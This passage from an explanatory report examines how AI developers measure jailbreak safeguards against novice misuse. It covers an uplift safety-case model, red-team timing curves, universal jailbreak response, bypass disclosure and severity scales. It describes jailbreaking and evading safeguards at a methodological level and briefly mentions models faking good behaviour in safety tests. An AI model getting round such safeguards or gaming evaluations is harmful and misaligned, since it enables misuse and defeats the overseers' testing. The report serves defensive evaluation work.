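| a | Attempts per year | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Threat experts |
| Attempt lengths | How long novices keep trying before they stop | Threat experts |
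| p_none | Chance of success after a given time with no assistant | Threat experts |
| p_pre | The same chance with an unguarded assistant | Threat experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per week to an unguarded assistant | Threat experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | The red team's curves |

The annual risk in any scenario is a × D × the average chance of success over all the attempt lengths. The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. To find the chance of success with the guarded assistant, p_post, the model delays the unguarded one:

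p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A novice who needs r requests would finish them in r/Q weeks with an unguarded assistant. With safeguards, the same novice reaches the same point E(r) weeks later. In this model the safeguards never make the harm impossible. They reduce it because many novices give up before they get far enough. (The printed formula for the risk with no assistant contains p_pre, apparently a misprint for p_none. Taken literally, it would make the uplift of every guarded assistant zero or negative.)

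Clymer and colleagues put example settings on an interactive website but print none in the paper, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year, each success causes $100 million of damage, and a novice makes 10 requests a week, each of which takes an extra working day to get past the safeguards. Ten requests then take two extra working weeks, so a novice achieves as much in three weeks with the guarded assistant as in one week with the unguarded one. A 12-week attempt gets as far as a 4-week attempt would without safeguards, and a 24-week attempt gets as far as an 8-week one.

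| Length of attempt | Attempts per year | Chance with no assistant | Unguarded assistant | Guarded, one day per request | Guarded, half a day per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 70 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 20 | 0.1% | 4% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 24 weeks | 10 | 0.5% | 12% | 2% | 4% |
| Expected damage per year | | $7 million | $235 million | $30 million | $64 million |
| Uplift | | | $228 million | $23 million | $57 million |

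(The last two columns also use the unguarded assistant's chances at 2, 6 and 8 weeks, which are 0%, 1.2% and 2%.)

With a threshold of $50 million, the developer could release the assistant if the red team needed a day per request, but not if it needed half a day. The decision depends on a difference of four working hours in a measurement from a few dozen people at most.

The other inputs matter just as much, and no red team can check them. If the experts underestimated the number of attempts by a factor of three, the uplift in the one-day case would be $69 million, and the same safeguards would fail. Several parts of the case rest on expert assessment alone, including the claim that the requests are representative. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also warn against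 compensating with very cautious assumptions, because frequent false alarms would burden companies unnecessarily.

### The response after release

The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, and then continues the red teaming, perhaps as a bounty programme, for as long as the assistant is available. If the estimate is later on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

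Clymer and colleagues check whether a month is short enough by simulating the worst case. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes all the safeguards useless. The risk then rises quickly before levelling off. In the paper's example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold.

The month begins when the developer identifies the problem, so in that example the developer has about two months to notice the jailbreak. It would have less time if attempts were shorter or if the risk had started closer to the threshold. A developer that follows the example therefore needs an estimate of how quickly it would learn of a jailbreak, which red-team curves don't provide.

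### Where layer tests enter

The uplift model doesn't include miss rates, because time is its only measurement of the safeguards. Even so, the developer tests some safeguards separately and adds the results.

Account bans are the main example. A red teamer who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results become erratic. So in the main test, the developer bans nobody, tells red teamers when they would have lost an account, and adds time to their scores. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust that figure for methods that testers can't legally use, such as some kinds of identity fraud.

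Suppose that a red teamer needs 10 hours to get a request answered and would have lost four accounts in the process. If opening a new account takes 20 hours, the total is 90 hours, and 80 of them come from the ban test. Adding times doesn't require assuming that layers fail independently, but it does require assuming that the attacker does one thing at a time. Two people working together could open accounts and search for jailbreaks at the same time. An attacker could also buy accounts that somebody else had opened, in which case 20 hours per account would be much too high.

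Patching needs a separate test because a red teamer works faster than a real attacker. In the example, the developer patches every 24 hours, and experts judge that a novice can use only about three answers a day. A red teamer with a universal jailbreak could get answers to the whole set of requests before the first patch. The developer therefore patches the test system after every three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. If jailbreaks are rare, the developer can make several variations of each one and give them to different red teamers to test the patching process on more cases.

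Layer tests can also show where the red team should look, which the uplift model doesn't capture. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, monitors missed nearly four times as large a share of harmful exchanges in cybersecurity as in biology. A red team with limited time would learn more from attacking the cyber safeguards, although the difference may partly reflect harder examples.

Layer-by-layer tests are the quickest check after a small change to one layer. If that layer alters what later layers receive, as two layers in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack did, the developer should also run some attempts against the whole system.

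Finally, when a red teamer succeeds, the developer can replay the conversation through each layer and see which ones missed it.

### Do the testers resemble the attackers?

The safety case depends on the claim that red teamers are, on average, more competent than novice attackers, have at least the same resources, and want to succeed. To support this claim, the developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards and pays them a wage plus a bonus for results. It drops those who do much worse than the others and hires nobody who owns shares in the company, since a shareholder would gain from a successful launch. Bounty participants earn money only when they succeed.

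These measures make it plausible that the average tester is better than the average novice. But the harm may depend on the best attacker. The model treats attempts as independent, as if each novice had to find a way past the safeguards alone, but in practice one person can find a jailbreak and publish it.

In the invented example, suppose that 2% of novices can find a universal jailbreak that removes the extra day per request. If they keep it to themselves, the uplift rises from $23 million to about $27 million. If one of them publishes it and everyone uses it, the uplift is $228 million. The independence assumption is a problem here for the same reason as when testers multiply the layers' miss rates. Clymer and colleagues recognise this danger and simulate a sudden universal jailbreak to try to account for it. Protection then depends on how quickly the developer responds, and the red team's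 original curves no longer matter.

The case also leaves out skilled attackers. It assumes, based on expert assessment of capability tests, that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices. A developer could not have defended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with this argument alone, because American officials were worried about foreign military intelligence services. The developer would have needed a second argument covering attackers with specialists and months to work.

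### How quickly a finding spreads and how long evidence lasts

One month is a reasonable limit only if the harm takes months. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave faster threats as an open problem. In some cyberattacks, an attacker might need only a few days with a jailbroken model to break into a company. For that kind of harm, the developer would have to rely on safeguards that act within minutes, such as classifiers and automatic suspensions, and the estimate from the simulation would provide little reassurance.

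The developer may not control the timetable either. According to a source at Anthropic, the US government gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. The worked example does not account for a regulator setting a shorter deadline than the developer's own.

Test results also go out of date. The imaginary developer updates its models daily, so a system red-teamed at the start of a month has changed about thirty times by the end of it. Most of those changes should make the system stronger, but an update can also weaken a layer or break the connection between two layers. UK AISI had this problem with GPT-5.5, when OpenAI changed the safeguards after the institute's attack and a configuration problem stopped the institute from checking the final version.

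Continuous red teaming keeps the evidence up to date, but testers who stay for months eventually receive requests they have already fulfilled. They then know what a correct answer looks like, which a novice would not. The developer could withhold the answers and penalise wrong submissions, which is closest to a novice's situation but works only with testers who don't know the answers. Giving every tester the answers from the start would remove the difference in what testers know, but it would also make the attack easier than it is in reality, so the estimated risk would be too high. In the main example, the developer withholds the answers and lets testers submit without penalty, but limits how often they can do it.

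Some evidence goes out of date as models improve. The case includes a claim that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues supported this claim in 2025 partly by noting that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. A developer that reuses the argument for a 2026 model would have to show again that the model lacks this ability.

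### What a short test leaves out

An attack campaign lasting a few days, whether on one layer or the whole stack, measures the safeguards that act during a conversation, but several other safeguards work over weeks.

Retained logs are one of these. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, so when it learns of a new technique, it can search for people who have already used it. The search doesn't undo the help they received, but it may interrupt an attempt that needs another two months. To measure this, a developer could leave red teamers' conversations in the logs among ordinary ones and record how many days reviewers take to find them. OpenAI's two-day enforcement test was similar, but it measured whether active attackers reached human review and reported no figure for how long that took.

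Reports from users and bounty hunters exist only after release. Their value depends on how many people look for weaknesses, how many of those report what they find, and how soon the developer acts. A developer can estimate how quickly it acts from its own records, and could publish the typical time between a report and a working fix. The number of people who find a jailbreak and don't report it is much harder to estimate.

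Testing one company's product doesn't cover attackers who switch to another company's. FAR.AI points out in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) that an attacker can take a request that one model refuses to another model. Attackers can also reuse their methods. Of the 500 attacks FAR.AI's expert assembled, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since those numbers add up to 616, at least 116 of the attacks must have been universal for both models, though perhaps not for the same kind of harm.

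The uplift model does not handle this well because its result depends on what counts as "no assistant". If a rival already sells an unguarded assistant of the same ability, the existing risk in the invented example is $235 million a year, and a second unguarded assistant adds nothing. Two rivals could each justify an unguarded release by pointing to the other's. If the baseline leaves out every company's AI, each developer is held responsible for harm that an attacker could have caused with another company's product. The first baseline measures what one release changes, which matters to the company deciding whether to release. A government that wants to limit the total harm from AI needs the second, or a model that covers all the companies together.

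### Reporting bypasses as security flaws

The safety case relies on people outside the company finding and reporting jailbreaks, and the software industry has decades of experience with outsiders reporting flaws. In September 2025 UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, published *From bugs to bypasses*, which explores how far that experience applies to AI. The NCSC's technical director for AI security research, named only as Kate S, wrote it with Robert Kirk of UK AISI, who also co-wrote the safety case. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that they broadly welcomed efforts to crowdsource the finding and fixing of bypasses.

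The agencies started from the NCSC's Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit, its guide to receiving reports of software flaws, and suggested principles for programmes that receive reports of safeguard bypasses, whether or not they pay for them. According to Professional Security, they also drew on UK AISI's work judging a Gray Swan red-teaming contest and set out prerequisites without which a company might not handle the reports properly.

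The comparison with software is useful but incomplete. Unlike most software flaws, the same jailbreak may fail on one try and succeed on the next, so a report needs a success rate and confirming a fix takes many attempts. A stricter classifier also refuses more harmless requests, a drawback most software patches don't have. FAR.AI's 116 shared attacks suggest that someone who reports a jailbreak to only one company may leave others exposed. Broad non-disclosure agreements, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise, make that more likely.

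### A common scale for severity

A company that receives many bypass reports needs to know which to address first, and the dispute over Fable 5 showed that a company and a government could disagree completely about one bypass. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft five-level severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

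Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if nobody could fix it soon.

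The first question matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of the software flaw Log4Shell. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

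In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its own framework, which covers only cyber jailbreaks. It has nearly the same four factors, which Business Standard lists as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws. The framework scores each factor from 0 to 3 and separates how severe a jailbreak is from how likely attackers are to use it. The baseline for capability gain moves as other tools improve. The Forum advises against relying on this version yet and is taking comments until 21 December 2026.

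The factors correspond roughly to parts of the uplift model. Capability gain compares the unguarded assistant with no assistant, scope concerns how many requests one jailbreak unlocks, and ease of deployment is close to the evasion time E(r). The model has no counterpart to ease of discovery, which is a judgement of how soon other people will have the jailbreak.

The moving baseline has the same weakness as the baseline in the uplift model. Anthropic says several other models could reproduce everything the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5, so their bypass would probably score zero or close to it under Anthropic's draft. That score would be reasonable if Anthropic's account is complete. But the score depends on which examples a reporter tried, and a technique shown only on easy tasks may also work on hard ones. Reviewers should therefore test a reported technique on the hardest tasks the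 safeguards are meant to block before giving it a low score.

Another objection is that AI companies are writing the rules themselves. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* raised it in July against Anthropic's draft, although the outlet agreed that the Amazon bypass was minor at most. More companies back the Forum's version, but they would still be scoring failures of their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had already objected to developers grading themselves. A published scale at least lets outsiders calculate their own score and challenge the company's, but only if the company releases its evidence.

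A severity scale also can't be applied when a test finds no jailbreak, which is the case for many of the results that developers publish. Comparing such results requires a common method of attack. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. The first of its four principles is comparability across companies.

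Gray Swan has begun to supply such comparisons with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in late 2026, which runs the same private tests on each new model. In the chemical weapons tests, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, so the single-attempt rates understate what a persistent attacker could do. Gray Swan also runs bounties for Anthropic, one of the developers it compares, but says that it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes.
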